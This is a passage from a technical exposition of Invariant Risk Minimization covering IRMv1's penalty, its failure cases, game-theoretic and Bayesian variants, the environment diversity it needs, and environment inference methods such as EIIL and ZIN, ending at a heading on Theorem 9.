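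Step 4 uses two halves of the batch to avoid a bias. Squaring the derivative estimated from a single batch overestimates the penalty on average, because the expected value of the result is the square of the true derivative plus the variance of the estimate. The sampling errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected value of the product of their derivatives is the square of the true derivative, although a single product can be negative.

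Step 6 is slower than in ordinary training because the total already contains a derivative, so the computer must differentiate twice.

The schedule in step 7 comes from the experiments on Colored MNIST, a test problem made by tinting handwritten digits red or green. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that training lasts 501 steps, with the weight $\lambda$ at 1 for the first 50 to 250 steps and then at a value between 100 and 1,000,000. The switching step and the later value are drawn at random for each run. The sample code in the 2019 paper instead keeps the equivalent of $\lambda = 100{,}000$ for all 50,000 steps of a small linear problem.

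One likely reason for starting with a small $\lambda$ is that a network that always outputs zero has no penalty. A large $\lambda$ could push the network to that useless solution before it has learned anything. Kamath and colleagues note that there is no known principled way to choose $\lambda$.

### The penalty weight in the three-variable example

For the rule $\hat{Y} = aX_1 + bX_2$, the condition of Theorem 4 is the calibration condition from the previous section. Only $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = 0$ satisfy it for both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$, and $\hat{Y} = X_1$ has the lower risk.

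With one environment, the solutions form an ellipse in the plane of $a$ and $b$. At $s = 10$ it passes through $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0.95)$ and $(0.09, 0.91)$, which are the least-squares rules for no inputs, $X_1$ alone, $X_2$ alone and both inputs, respectively. The rule that uses both inputs has the lowest risk of all linear rules in that environment, so IRM with a single environment gives the same result as ERM.

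The ellipse for $s = 20$ touches the first one at $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ without crossing it. Near the causal rule, the two curves therefore run almost together, and rules that put a small weight on $X_2$ nearly satisfy both conditions. This matters for IRMv1, which trades the penalty against the risk. Minimizing its objective for the two environments, with unlimited data, gives these weights:

| Penalty weight λ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ |
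|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

When $\lambda$ is large, the weight on $X_2$ shrinks roughly in proportion to $\lambda^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes a penalty about eight times as strong. The weight never reaches zero. If an intervention fixes $X_2$ at one million, even the rule in the last row has a squared error of around $7 \times 10^8$, which is over a thousand times smaller than the ERM rule's error, but the causal rule's error is only 10. Replacing the exact constraint with the penalty therefore loses the guarantee of a finite worst-case risk.

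The IRMv1 objective can also be difficult to minimize because it is not convex, even for linear rules and the squared error. The solutions to the invariance condition can form several separate pieces, one of which contains the zero rule, so the result of training depends on the starting point.

### Non-invariant rules with no penalty

Theorem 4 guarantees that a linear rule has a linear classifier optimal in every environment. The definition of invariance is stricter, since it requires the classifier to be the best of all functions of the features. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledged this gap and left for later work the question of whether a non-invariant predictor could have no penalty and a low enough risk to be selected.

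Kamath and colleagues found such predictors in a problem with only two binary inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. $X_1$ is a copy of $Y$ whose sign is flipped with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment. $X_2$ is another copy, flipped with a probability $\beta_e$ that varies between environments. This is a simplified Colored MNIST, where $X_1$ stands for the shape of the digit and $X_2$ for its colour. Only two predictors are invariant in the full sense. One is always zero, and the other, $(1 - 2\alpha)X_1$, uses only the shape.

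With the values that correspond to the original experiment, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e$ of 0.1 and 0.2, the approximation works. The full problem and its linear version both select $0.5X_1$. In a test environment where colour is misleading 90% of the time, this rule has a loss of 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM. (The loss here is half the squared error.)

The result changes if shape is the more reliable cue. Take $\alpha = 0.1$ and training environments with $\beta_e$ of 0.2 and 0.25, and again test at $\beta_e = 0.9$:

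| Method | Rule selected | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | $0.69X_1 + 0.25X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Full IRM problem | $0.80X_1$ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear version | $0.63X_1 + 0.33X_2$ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | $0$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The linear version relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the test environment. Kamath and colleagues report a test loss of 0.28 for ERM, but their ERM rule gives 0.30. The ranking is the same with either figure. All three trained rules agree on the sign of every prediction because each gives shape more weight than colour, so the linear version's higher loss comes from misplaced confidence rather than from more wrong labels.

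A derivation that Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, sent to Kamath and colleagues explains where the extra rule comes from. Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1 - 2\beta_e$, which are the correlations of the two inputs with the label. For a rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the penalty in environment $e$ is zero when

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1 a + w_2 b_e$$

If this holds for two different values of $b_e$, the terms that contain $b_e$ must balance on their own, which gives $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, and then $w_1$ is either 0 or $a$. These are the two truly invariant rules. The other way is

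$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These solutions exist when $a^2 > 1/2$, which means $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. Since $b_e$ has dropped out, their penalty is zero at every value of $\beta_e$, so even infinitely many environments of the same kind cannot exclude them. The linear version still selects the rule in the table as long as every training environment has $\beta_e$ below 0.28.

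The selected rule passes the linear test but is miscalibrated. In the first training environment, when shape and colour agree, it predicts 0.956, but the true average of the label is 0.946. When they disagree, it predicts 0.294 in the direction of the shape, but the true average is 0.385. So the rule is slightly overconfident in common cases and clearly underconfident in rarer ones. The penalty depends only on the sum of these errors, weighted by frequency and by the size of the prediction, and they cancel in that sum. They also cancel in the second environment, where they are larger. Full invariance requires the prediction to be right at each feature value, so it excludes the rule.

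Such cancellation cannot happen in the three-variable example, so the linear test gives the right answer there. Because all the variables are Gaussian with mean zero, the expected label is proportional to the prediction, and the prediction can be wrong only by a scaling factor.

Kamath and colleagues prove that replacing the scalar classifier with a linear one on any number of features does not change which predictors satisfy the constraint, provided the representation can be any function. Every invariant predictor satisfies it, but others can too. Increasing the penalty makes the problem worse, because the solution of IRMv1 moves steadily from the ERM rule to the linear version's rule as $\lambda$ grows, and its weight on colour rises. A similar failure occurs with the logistic loss when $\alpha$ is below 0.077.

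Kamath and colleagues then trained neural networks on the corresponding versions of Colored MNIST. On the original version, with the squared error, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. On the version built to expose the problem, the two methods performed about equally, although the theory had predicted that IRMv1 would do worse. The predicted failure was clearest in networks that processed shape and colour separately, particularly when colour was the stable cue.

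With limited data, IRMv1 can fail if $\lambda$ is too large. Kamath and colleagues took three two-bit environments on which IRM works and changed the flipping probabilities slightly, for example from 0.25 and 0.1 to 0.245 and 0.105, to imitate sampling error. No useful rule then satisfies the conditions exactly, and the linear version returns the zero rule. IRMv1 behaves much as before when $\lambda$ is small, but switches abruptly to the zero rule once $\lambda$ passes some point. A large $\lambda$ therefore needs a lot of data, but the three-variable example needs a large $\lambda$ to remove the effect.

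### When the risk of an invariant rule varies

Kamath and colleagues also raise an objection to the full problem. IRM selects the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk in training, but an invariant predictor's risk can change between environments, so the selected predictor may be a poor choice in other environments.

In their example, two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1. In every environment, the expected label is $0.3X_1$ given $X_1$ alone and $0.3X_2$ given $X_2$ alone. Both rules are invariant, but the relation between the label and the pair of inputs varies across environments, so no invariant rule can use both inputs. The probability that $X_2$ is zero also varies. It is $1/3 + 2\theta$, where the parameter $\theta$ lies between $-1/6$ and $1/3$.

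The rule $0.3X_1$ has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, while the rule $0.3X_2$ has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\theta$. If $\theta$ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects $0.3X_2$. However, $0.3X_1$ has the better worst case, because as $\theta$ approaches $1/3$, $X_2$ is almost always zero and the loss of $0.3X_2$ approaches 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero.

The difference is small in this example, and IRM finds the invariant rules. But a stricter test of the label given the features would not decide between them, because the whole conditional distribution is the same in every environment for both rules. Requiring the features and the label to have the same joint distribution in all environments would select $0.3X_1$. That requirement is too strong for many problems, since no predictor can meet it if a label value is more common in one environment than in another.

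### Changes to the derivation

Several later methods keep the aim of IRM but replace one of the steps that lead to IRMv1. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the first step, which turns the constraint into a penalty. It gives each environment its own classifier $w^e$ and makes predictions with the average of all the classifiers. Training updates one classifier at a time to lower the risk in its own environment, while the others stay fixed. When no environment's risk can be lowered by changing its classifier alone, the classifiers are at what game theory calls a Nash equilibrium.

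Ahuja and colleagues prove that the averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, if the set of permitted classifiers contains all sums and multiples of its members. Under this condition, each environment can produce any average by changing only its own classifier. With two environments, for instance, the first can obtain the average $w'$ by choosing $2w' - w^2$, where $w^2$ is the second environment's classifier. So if some other average had a lower risk in any environment, that environment could lower its risk by changing its classifier, and the state would not be an equilibrium. The proof does not require linear classifiers. The method can therefore enforce invariance in the full sense, which excludes rules like the one that Kamath and colleagues found.

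However, no known procedure is guaranteed to find an equilibrium in such games. On coloured pictures of clothing, the accuracy of the averaged classifier kept switching between about 88%, when it relied heavily on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training when accuracy was low, using a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy curve. The final classifier therefore relied little on colour because of the stopping rule, not because of the theorem. The classifiers in that experiment received the whole picture, including its colour, and the best use of colour differs between the environments, so no single classifier is optimal in both. By the theorem, unrestricted classifiers then have no equilibrium, which may be why the accuracy kept switching.

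*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) reviews other variants. One of them, BLOC-IRM (Zhang et al., 2023), also changes the first step, by keeping the two levels of the original problem but simplifying the inner one.

Pareto IRM (PAIR), which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes how training weighs the penalty against the risk. According to Yoshida and Slavakis, it treats the objectives of ERM, IRMv1 and REx as three separate goals and looks for Pareto-optimal trade-offs, in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. Including REx could help when risks vary between environments. In the example with two invariant rules, REx would favour $0.3X_1$, because its risk is the same in every environment. In the three-variable example, however, favouring equal risks would lead to the effect $X_2$.

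A single fitted classifier can look optimal because it has overfitted the training data. Bayesian IRM (Lin and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares posterior distributions over classifiers rather than single classifiers. Each distribution assigns a probability to every possible classifier given the data from one environment, and training encourages the distributions to agree across environments.

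For linear rules, a stricter test could replace the single scalar one by penalizing correlations between the errors and each input the rule uses, not just between the errors and the prediction. In the two-bit example, this test would penalize the rule that IRMv1 accepts. That rule's errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, but the average product of the errors and $X_2$ is 0.03 in one training environment and 0.08 in the other.

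Yoshida and Slavakis change the last step, the squared gradient. They start from a theorem that if the total training risk is at most $\delta$, the IRMv1 penalty in each environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ measures how fast the gradient can change. A large network can reach a very low training risk by any means, including using spurious features and memorizing examples. Its penalty is then close to zero whether or not the network is invariant, so the penalty no longer influences training.

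Their version squares the derivative for each example before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[ \big| \nabla_{w \mid w = 1.0}\, \ell(w \cdot \Phi(X^e), Y^e) \big|^2 \Big]$$

This quantity is an average over the data, so one can calculate it for hypothetical mixtures of environments, including those that give some environments negative weight. One form of the method uses the mixture with the largest penalty, subject to a limit on the negative weights. Another adds the variance of $J_e$ across environments, just as REx adds the variance of the risks.

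Because the derivative is squared before averaging, $J_e$ equals the original penalty plus the variance of the derivative across examples. The two-halves estimate in IRMv1 removes this variance. With $J_e$, an invariant rule has a nonzero penalty if the label is noisy. In the three-variable example, $J_e$ is $4s^2$ for the causal rule $\hat{Y} = X_1$, or 400 and 1,600 in the two environments. For $\hat{Y} = X_2$, it is $8s + 12$, or 92 and 172. Both the average penalty and its spread across environments are lower for the rule that uses the effect than for the one that uses the cause. Yoshida and Slavakis report more accurate causal weights than IRMv1 in simulations with the opposite arrangement, where the noise in $Y$ is constant and the noise in its effects varies.

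## How different the training environments must be

The training environments for IRM must differ enough that the relation between a spurious feature and the label changes across them, but they must all share the relation that IRM is supposed to find.

Two random halves of one dataset do not differ enough. Both follow the same distribution, so apart from sampling error, the best predictor on one half is also the best on the other. The ERM rule therefore satisfies Definition 3. There is in effect only one environment, and *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out that the invariance principle then has no effect on the classifier.

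Splitting the data on some variable makes the environments more varied, but it can destroy the relation they share. In the three-variable example, suppose $\sigma^2 = 10$ and the examples with a positive $X_2$ go in one environment and the rest in another. Among examples with $X_1 = 0$, the average $Y$ is about 2.4 in the first environment and −2.4 in the second, because $X_2$ tends to be positive when $Y$ is. The causal rule is therefore no longer invariant, but the ERM rule still is, because the sign of $X_2$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X_1$ and $X_2$ are known. IRM would then choose the ERM rule, which uses the effect $X_2$.

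Any split computed from the inputs alone has a similar problem. If the environment is a function of $X$, knowing it cannot change the expected label given all of $X$, so the best rule on the full input is invariant under any such split. Exposing a spurious feature requires a split based on information outside the input, such as the place or time of collection.

### Linear general position

For linear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues state how much variety is enough in their Assumption 8. Let $d$ be the number of inputs, $r$ the rank of the representation (the number of independent features it keeps) and $\epsilon^e$ the noise in $Y$ in environment $e$. The assumption, called linear general position of degree $r$, has two parts. The first sets how many environments there must be:

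$$d - r + \frac{d}{r} < |\mathcal{E}_{tr}|$$

The second is that, for every nonzero vector $x$ with $d$ entries,

$$\dim\Big(\mathrm{span}\big\{\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e]\big\}_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}}\Big) > d - r$$

In words, each environment contributes one vector, and together these vectors must cover more than $d - r$ independent directions.

The vector $x$ is the difference between the weights of a candidate rule and those of the causal rule. With squared error, the vector that environment $e$ contributes is half the gradient of its risk at the candidate rule. By Theorem 4, a representation can make a rule invariant only if it discards the gradient directions of every environment. A representation that keeps $r$ of $d$ directions can discard only $d - r$. If the gradients span more than $d - r$ dimensions, the candidate cannot be invariant, which leaves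 only the causal rule. Each extra environment in general position adds a gradient direction and so removes one degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions. The paper's main guarantee, Theorem 9, depends on this argument.

With 20 inputs and a representation of rank 10, the formula gives $20 - 10 + 2 = 12$, so the assumption requires more than 12 environments. A representation of rank 1 would need more than 39, and one that keeps all 20 directions would need at least two. A higher-rank representation needs fewer environments because it has fewer dimensions in which to discard gradients. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and a rank of 10, the assumption requires at least 853 environments.

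The three-variable example has $d = 2$ and $r = 1$, so the formula requires more than three environments, although two are enough to find the causal rule. Its environments fail the other half of the assumption no matter how many values of $\sigma^2$ they include. For a rule $\hat{Y} = cX_1$, half the gradient is $\sigma^2(c - 1,\, c - 2)$, which points in the same direction in every environment. IRM still succeeds because the only wrong rule its constraint allows is $\hat{Y} = 0$, which has a higher risk than the causal rule.

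Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that, given enough environments, failures of general position have measure zero, so input covariances drawn at random from a continuous distribution would satisfy the assumption with probability 1. But real environments often differ in only a few ways. The three-variable example violates the assumption because only $\sigma^2$ varies between its environments.

In their 2019 paper, Arjovsky and colleagues call their bound on the number of environments pessimistic. Their simulations with 20 inputs use three environments, although the formula would require 13. They suggest that in many problems, the expected label given the features can match across even two environments only if those features are the causal ones. A richer class of classifiers should also reduce the number of environments required, because each environment then rules out more predictors. Arjovsky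 and colleagues tried to formulate a version of the assumption for nonlinear representations but could not prove that it usually holds.

### When only the cause varies

Two environments are enough in the three-variable example because the noise in $Y$ changes between them. Keep the same causal graph, but fix the variances of $N_Y$ and $N_2$ at 1, and let only the variance of $X_1$ differ, say 1 in one environment and 10 in the other. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now equally precise estimates of $Y$ in both environments, so the best rule gives them equal weight:

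$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}X_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}X_2, \qquad \hat{Y} - Y = \tfrac{1}{2}(N_2 - N_Y)$$

The error does not contain $X_1$, so the variance of $X_1$ does not affect it. The rule is exactly invariant and has a risk of 1/2 in each environment, compared with 1 for the causal rule. IRM therefore selects it over the causal rule, as ERM does. If an intervention then fixes $X_2$ at one million, the squared error rises to about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$, while the causal rule's error stays at 1.

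Adding a thousand more environments that differ only in the variance of $X_1$ would not help, since the same rule is optimal in all of them. Adding one environment in which the variance of $N_2$ is 2 would be enough. The best weights there are 2/3 and 1/3, so the equal-weight rule fails the test, and the only linear rules that pass are $\hat{Y} = X_1$ and $\hat{Y} = 0$. So the kind of variation matters as well as the number of environments. Assumption 8 excludes the case where only the variance of $X_1$ changes, because the gradient at the equal-weight rule is then zero in every environment.

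Invariant causal prediction gets this case right because it returns only the inputs common to all the sets that pass its tests, here $X_1$. IRM chooses between the sets by risk, which favours the larger one. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* similarly concludes that adding non-descendants of $Y$ to the direct causes of $Y$ also gives an invariant set, so the direct causes are at best the smallest invariant set. Choosing the smallest set would not fix IRM, because Definition 3 compares only expected labels. The average of $Y$ is zero in both environments, so the smallest invariant set is the empty one.

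*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* gives conditions under which data from several environments determine the right set of inputs. Leaving out an invariant input must break invariance, adding a spurious input must make the associations differ between environments, and spurious inputs must not compensate exactly for a missing invariant one. In the failing example, adding $X_2$ does not make the associations differ between environments.

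### Measuring diversity

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, argue that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. They measure it by a separation parameter $\gamma$. Let $\mu_{e,j}(x)$ be the expected value of spurious feature $j$ in environment $e$ when the invariant features equal $x$. Then

$$\gamma^2 = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \big(\max_e \mu_{e,j}(X_{\mathrm{inv}}) - \min_e \mu_{e,j}(X_{\mathrm{inv}})\big)^2\Big]$$

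When $\gamma$, which measures how far apart the training environments are, is 0, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. When $\gamma$ is positive, the number of examples required in one model is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so environments half as far apart require four times as much data.

In the failing example, the expected value of $X_2$ given $X_1$ is $X_1$ in both environments, so $\gamma$ is zero, as it should be. But $\gamma$ remains zero after adding the environment with noisier $X_2$, even though that environment solves the problem. Because $\gamma$ depends only on averages, not on spread, a value of zero does not prove that the environments are useless.

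A large $\gamma$ does not prove that the environments are sufficient either. Suppose two spurious features both rise by 1 from one environment to the other. Then $\gamma = 1$, but the difference between the two features stays the same, so a model can still use it. Zhou and colleagues therefore also require the shifts to cover every spurious direction. With $m$ environments there are at most $m - 1$ independent shifts, so ten spurious directions need at least 11 environments in their shift model, close to the 13 required by Assumption 8.

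For real data, where nobody knows which features are spurious, Zhou and colleagues propose a simpler estimate. For each feature, they take its correlation with the label in every environment and subtract the lowest value from the highest. The estimate is the median of these differences over all the features. It can mislead because a change in the spread of a cause also changes correlations. In the failing example, the correlation of $X_1$ with $Y$ goes from 0.71 to 0.95 and that of $X_2$ from 0.82 to 0.96. The estimate is about 0.19, although the environments don't help identify $X_2$ as spurious.

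Even when the training environments are very diverse, the invariant feature may be hard to find. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the feature from a moderate amount of data. No fast algorithm can find the feature from a similar amount if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. That assumption is unproven, and the result concerns the worst case, so it does not show that typical datasets are this difficult.

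### When the environment drives both the label and the spurious feature

Environments can also differ so much that a network learns to recognize them. Definition 3 does not constrain features that reveal the environment. In *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built a dataset in which such features also predict the label well. In an abstract for the paper, they describe the environment as a common cause of the label and the spurious feature.

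Their dataset, CMNIST+, is a version of Colored MNIST with three colours. 90% of the pictures in the first training environment belong to class 1, but only 10% in the second. Knowing the environment is therefore enough to guess the label correctly 90% of the time, while the shape of the digit is right only 75% of the time. Colour depends on both the label and the environment, with a strength set by a parameter $\rho$:

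| Environment | Share in class 1 | Most common colour in class 1 | Most common colour in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training | 90% | green (probability ρ) | red (probability ρ) |
| Second training | 10% | blue (probability ρ) | red (probability ρ) |
| Test | 50% | red (80%) | green or blue (40% each) |

At $\rho = 0.9$, about 82% of the pictures in the first environment are green and 14% are red, while in the second 5% are green and 82% are red. A network can therefore use colour to guess the environment and then predict its more common class. In the test environment, a rule that treats red as a sign of class 0 is right only 20% of the time. Guo and colleagues found that IRM's test accuracy fell sharply once $\rho$ exceeded 0.75. Balancing the two classes within each environment did not solve the problem.

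The original Colored MNIST has no such shortcut. Its two training environments have the same mix of labels and differ only slightly in how well colour predicts them, so colour reveals little about the environment.

Guo and colleagues combine IRM with a second penalty that encourages each class to have the same feature distribution in every environment. The environments then share feature values at which the invariance condition can be checked. This greatly improves accuracy on CMNIST+, but the two penalties can conflict. In the three-variable example, matching the features given $Y$ rules out the cause $X_1$, and invariance rules out the effect $X_2$. The only linear rule that satisfies both is $\hat{Y} = 0$.

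*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) checks for the opposite problem in environments that its method constructs. It measures how much information the inputs carry about the environment, and assumes an invariance penalty has no effect unless at least one single input carries 0.05 nats or more (a unit of information; a fair coin flip carries 0.69). The check catches random splits, but the environments in which only $X_1$ varies would pass it easily. So would a partition computed from the inputs, which leaves the best full-input rule invariant. CMNIST+ shows that a high score can even be a warning sign.

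### Environment labels from metadata

The most direct source of environment labels is a record of the hospital, camera or year the data came from. Often no such record exists, or privacy rules prevent its use. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, add that even when records are plentiful, it is unclear how to use them to define environments. The records for a medical image may list its device, department and hospital, each of which gives a different division into environments.

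Lopez-Paz calls the lack of a general method for choosing environments a central obstacle to out-of-distribution generalization. He cites Russo (2014) on invariance in the social sciences, where defining the population and its relevant subgroups is already a large part of the research. The choice of environments also determines what counts as spurious. If all the training pictures come from one country, dividing them by camera may reveal cues that depend on the camera but not those that depend on the country.

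### Inferring environments from a model's mistakes

Creager and colleagues propose a way to do without labels, called Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL). It looks for the split of the pooled data that most strongly violates invariance for an existing model:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data, usually with ERM.
2. Keep the model fixed and give every training example a probability of belonging to the first of two environments. Adjust these probabilities to make the IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
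3. Treat the result as the environments, and train a new model on them with an invariant method.

Suppose the reference model predicts the label from colour alone. The split that most strongly violates invariance puts the pictures whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other, so colour is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. On Colored MNIST, the digit's shape is equally reliable in both environments because errors in shape and colour are independent, so an invariant learner will drop colour and keep shape.

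The contrast is much stronger than in the original environments, where colour predicts the label correctly 80% and 90% of the time. In experiments by Creager and colleagues, IRM's test accuracy was 68.4% with the inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, compared with 13.8% for ERM. The two IRM results differ by about as much as results vary between runs.

EIIL also helped on more realistic data, although there the last step used GroupDRO, a version of distributionally robust optimization, instead of IRM. Waterbirds is a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match their habitats. Accuracy on the worst group, such as water birds on land, rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7% with EIIL. GroupDRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%. On online comments labelled for toxicity, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. Creager and colleagues chose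 the training settings of every method in the comments experiment by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so that experiment still needed some group labels.

EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST, which controls how reliable shape is. With more than 20% wrong labels, ERM relies on colour, and EIIL does at least as well as IRM with the original environments. With less than 10%, shape is the better cue and ERM relies on it. EIIL then splits the data so that shape looks unreliable, and the final model wrongly discards it. ERM alone works well in this case. On Waterbirds, a partly trained reference model gave better environments than a fully trained one, probably because networks learn easy background cues first.

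### What pooled data cannot determine

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can reliably find the invariant features from pooled inputs and labels without further assumptions. Their counterexample has two binary inputs, which one can think of as the shape and colour of a digit, and this pooled distribution:

| Shape agrees with label | Colour agrees with label | Share of examples |
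|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 63.75% |
| Yes | No | 11.25% |
| No | Yes | 21.25% |
| No | No | 3.75% |

These data could come from two environments in which shape is always right 75% of the time, while colour is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In that case, shape is the invariant feature. They could also come from environments in which colour is always right 85% of the time, while shape is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, which makes colour the invariant feature. The pooled distributions are identical, so a method trained only on the pooled data has to give the same answer in both cases. Lin and colleagues prove that a similar alternative exists for any pooled distribution produced by this kind of model, as long as the spurious features are related to the label.

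To test this, they made a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is the invariant cue. The table gives test accuracies, with the last row showing ERM trained only on the correct cue.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM, correct cue only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

ERM relies on colour in both datasets, and EIIL discards colour in both, so each does badly on one of them. Only IRM, which receives the environment labels, does well on both. EIIL's success on Colored MNIST therefore depends on the assumption that the cue ERM relies on is spurious.

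Lin and colleagues propose to supply the missing information through an auxiliary variable $Z$, such as the time or place of each observation. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that assigns each example to one of $K$ environments, possibly in fractions. It trains the predictor and the partition against each other:

$$\min_{w,\,\Phi}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ R(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[R_k(w \circ \Phi) - R_k(w_k \circ \Phi)\big]$$

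Here $R_k$ is the risk in inferred environment $k$, and $w_k$ is a classifier fitted to that environment alone. The bracketed term measures how much a separate classifier would improve on the shared one. If $\Phi$ uses a feature whose relation to the label changes with $Z$, some partition will make this term large, and training will push $\Phi$ to drop the feature.

The guarantee requires two conditions on $Z$. First, $Z$ must give no further information about the label once the invariant features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, the feature's relation to the label must change across some partition based on $Z$. Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary and sufficient under some further assumptions. If the first fails, the method drops invariant features, and if the second fails, it keeps spurious ones. A $Z$ that is a direct cause or effect of the label violates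 the first condition, as does an arbitrary assignment of individual examples, which EIIL uses.

In a simulation, the spurious feature predicted the label correctly for 99.9% of examples in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN received only the time of each example, not its environment, and its worst test accuracy was 85.4%, almost the same as IRM's 85.5% with the true environments. ERM reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

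The results on real data depended on the choice of $Z$. One task was to recognize smiles in photographs of celebrities, where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. With one annotation as $Z$, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ERM's. With seven annotations it rose to 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with environments based on gender. Another task was to identify land cover in Africa after training on other continents. Location worked better as $Z$ than climate did (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that climate gives direct information about land cover, which violates the first condition.

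Instead of environment labels, ZIN requires causal knowledge about $Z$, which the data alone cannot confirm. The proofs cover the selection of given features and linear combinations of them, but not features learned by a general neural network.

### Later work on inferring environments

Later methods mostly change how the partition and the predictor are trained together. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) alternates between inferring environments with one network and learning invariant features from them with another. The learned features then help improve the partition, so the result depends less on a single reference model than in EIIL. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) also addresses data without environment labels and draws on ZIN.

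*Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) starts from the usual assumption that the distribution of the label given some representation is the same in every environment. It uses this assumption only to motivate a search for diverse environments, not to prove its formal guarantees. This avoids a claim that pooled data cannot support, but as a result the guarantees do not establish that the learned features are invariant.

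*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) considers trajectories, which are records of a system changing over time, when even the number of environments is unknown. It chooses each trajectory's environment and the model's parameters together to minimize the total loss. EIIL, by contrast, keeps the model fixed and chooses the split that makes it look least invariant. Trajectories also provide information missing from Lin and colleagues' counterexample, because all the observations in a trajectory are known to come from the same environment.

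## When an invariant predictor uses the causes, and when it does not

The argument that IRM finds the causes of a label has four premises. All the environments share one causal model, and they differ only through valid interventions on it. The training environments are diverse enough that only the causal relation holds in all of them. Finally, training solves the IRM problem exactly. The 2019 paper proves a version of the conclusion for linear representations. Later work has mostly examined what happens when a premise fails, and whether any similar result holds for neural networks.

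### Valid interventions

Arjovsky and colleagues specify in their Definition 7 which interventions count. An intervention is valid if

1. the causal graph still has no cycles,
2. the expected value of $Y$ given its direct causes stays the same, and
3. the variance of $Y$ given its direct causes stays within a finite range.

The set $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ then contains every distribution that valid interventions can produce.

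The second condition matters most. If annotators in one country also call bison "cows", the equation for $Y$ is different there, and no feature of the animal has the same relation to the label in both countries. The third condition limits the noise in $Y$. Without a limit, every predictor could have an infinite worst-case risk, and we couldn't compare predictors. Measuring each environment's risk against its own baseline would make this condition unnecessary.

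Arjovsky and colleagues state that, for this set of environments, a predictor is invariant across $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ if and only if it has the lowest worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts the expected label from the direct causes alone. In the three-variable example, that predictor is $\hat{Y} = X_1$. The rule $\hat{Y} = 0$ is also invariant in the two training environments, but not across $\mathcal{E}_{all}$, because an intervention that fixes $X_1$ at 5 raises the average of $Y$ to 5.

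The 2019 paper does not prove the link to worst-case risk, but Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) prove a version of it for squared error in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*. They assume that the label has the same expected value and variance given the invariant features in every environment, and that in at least one environment the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In that environment, no predictor has lower risk than the expected label given the invariant features. This predictor has the same risk in every environment, so its worst-case risk is the lowest possible. In the three-variable example with fixed noise in $Y$, holding $X_2$ constant creates such an environment.

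### Theorem 9

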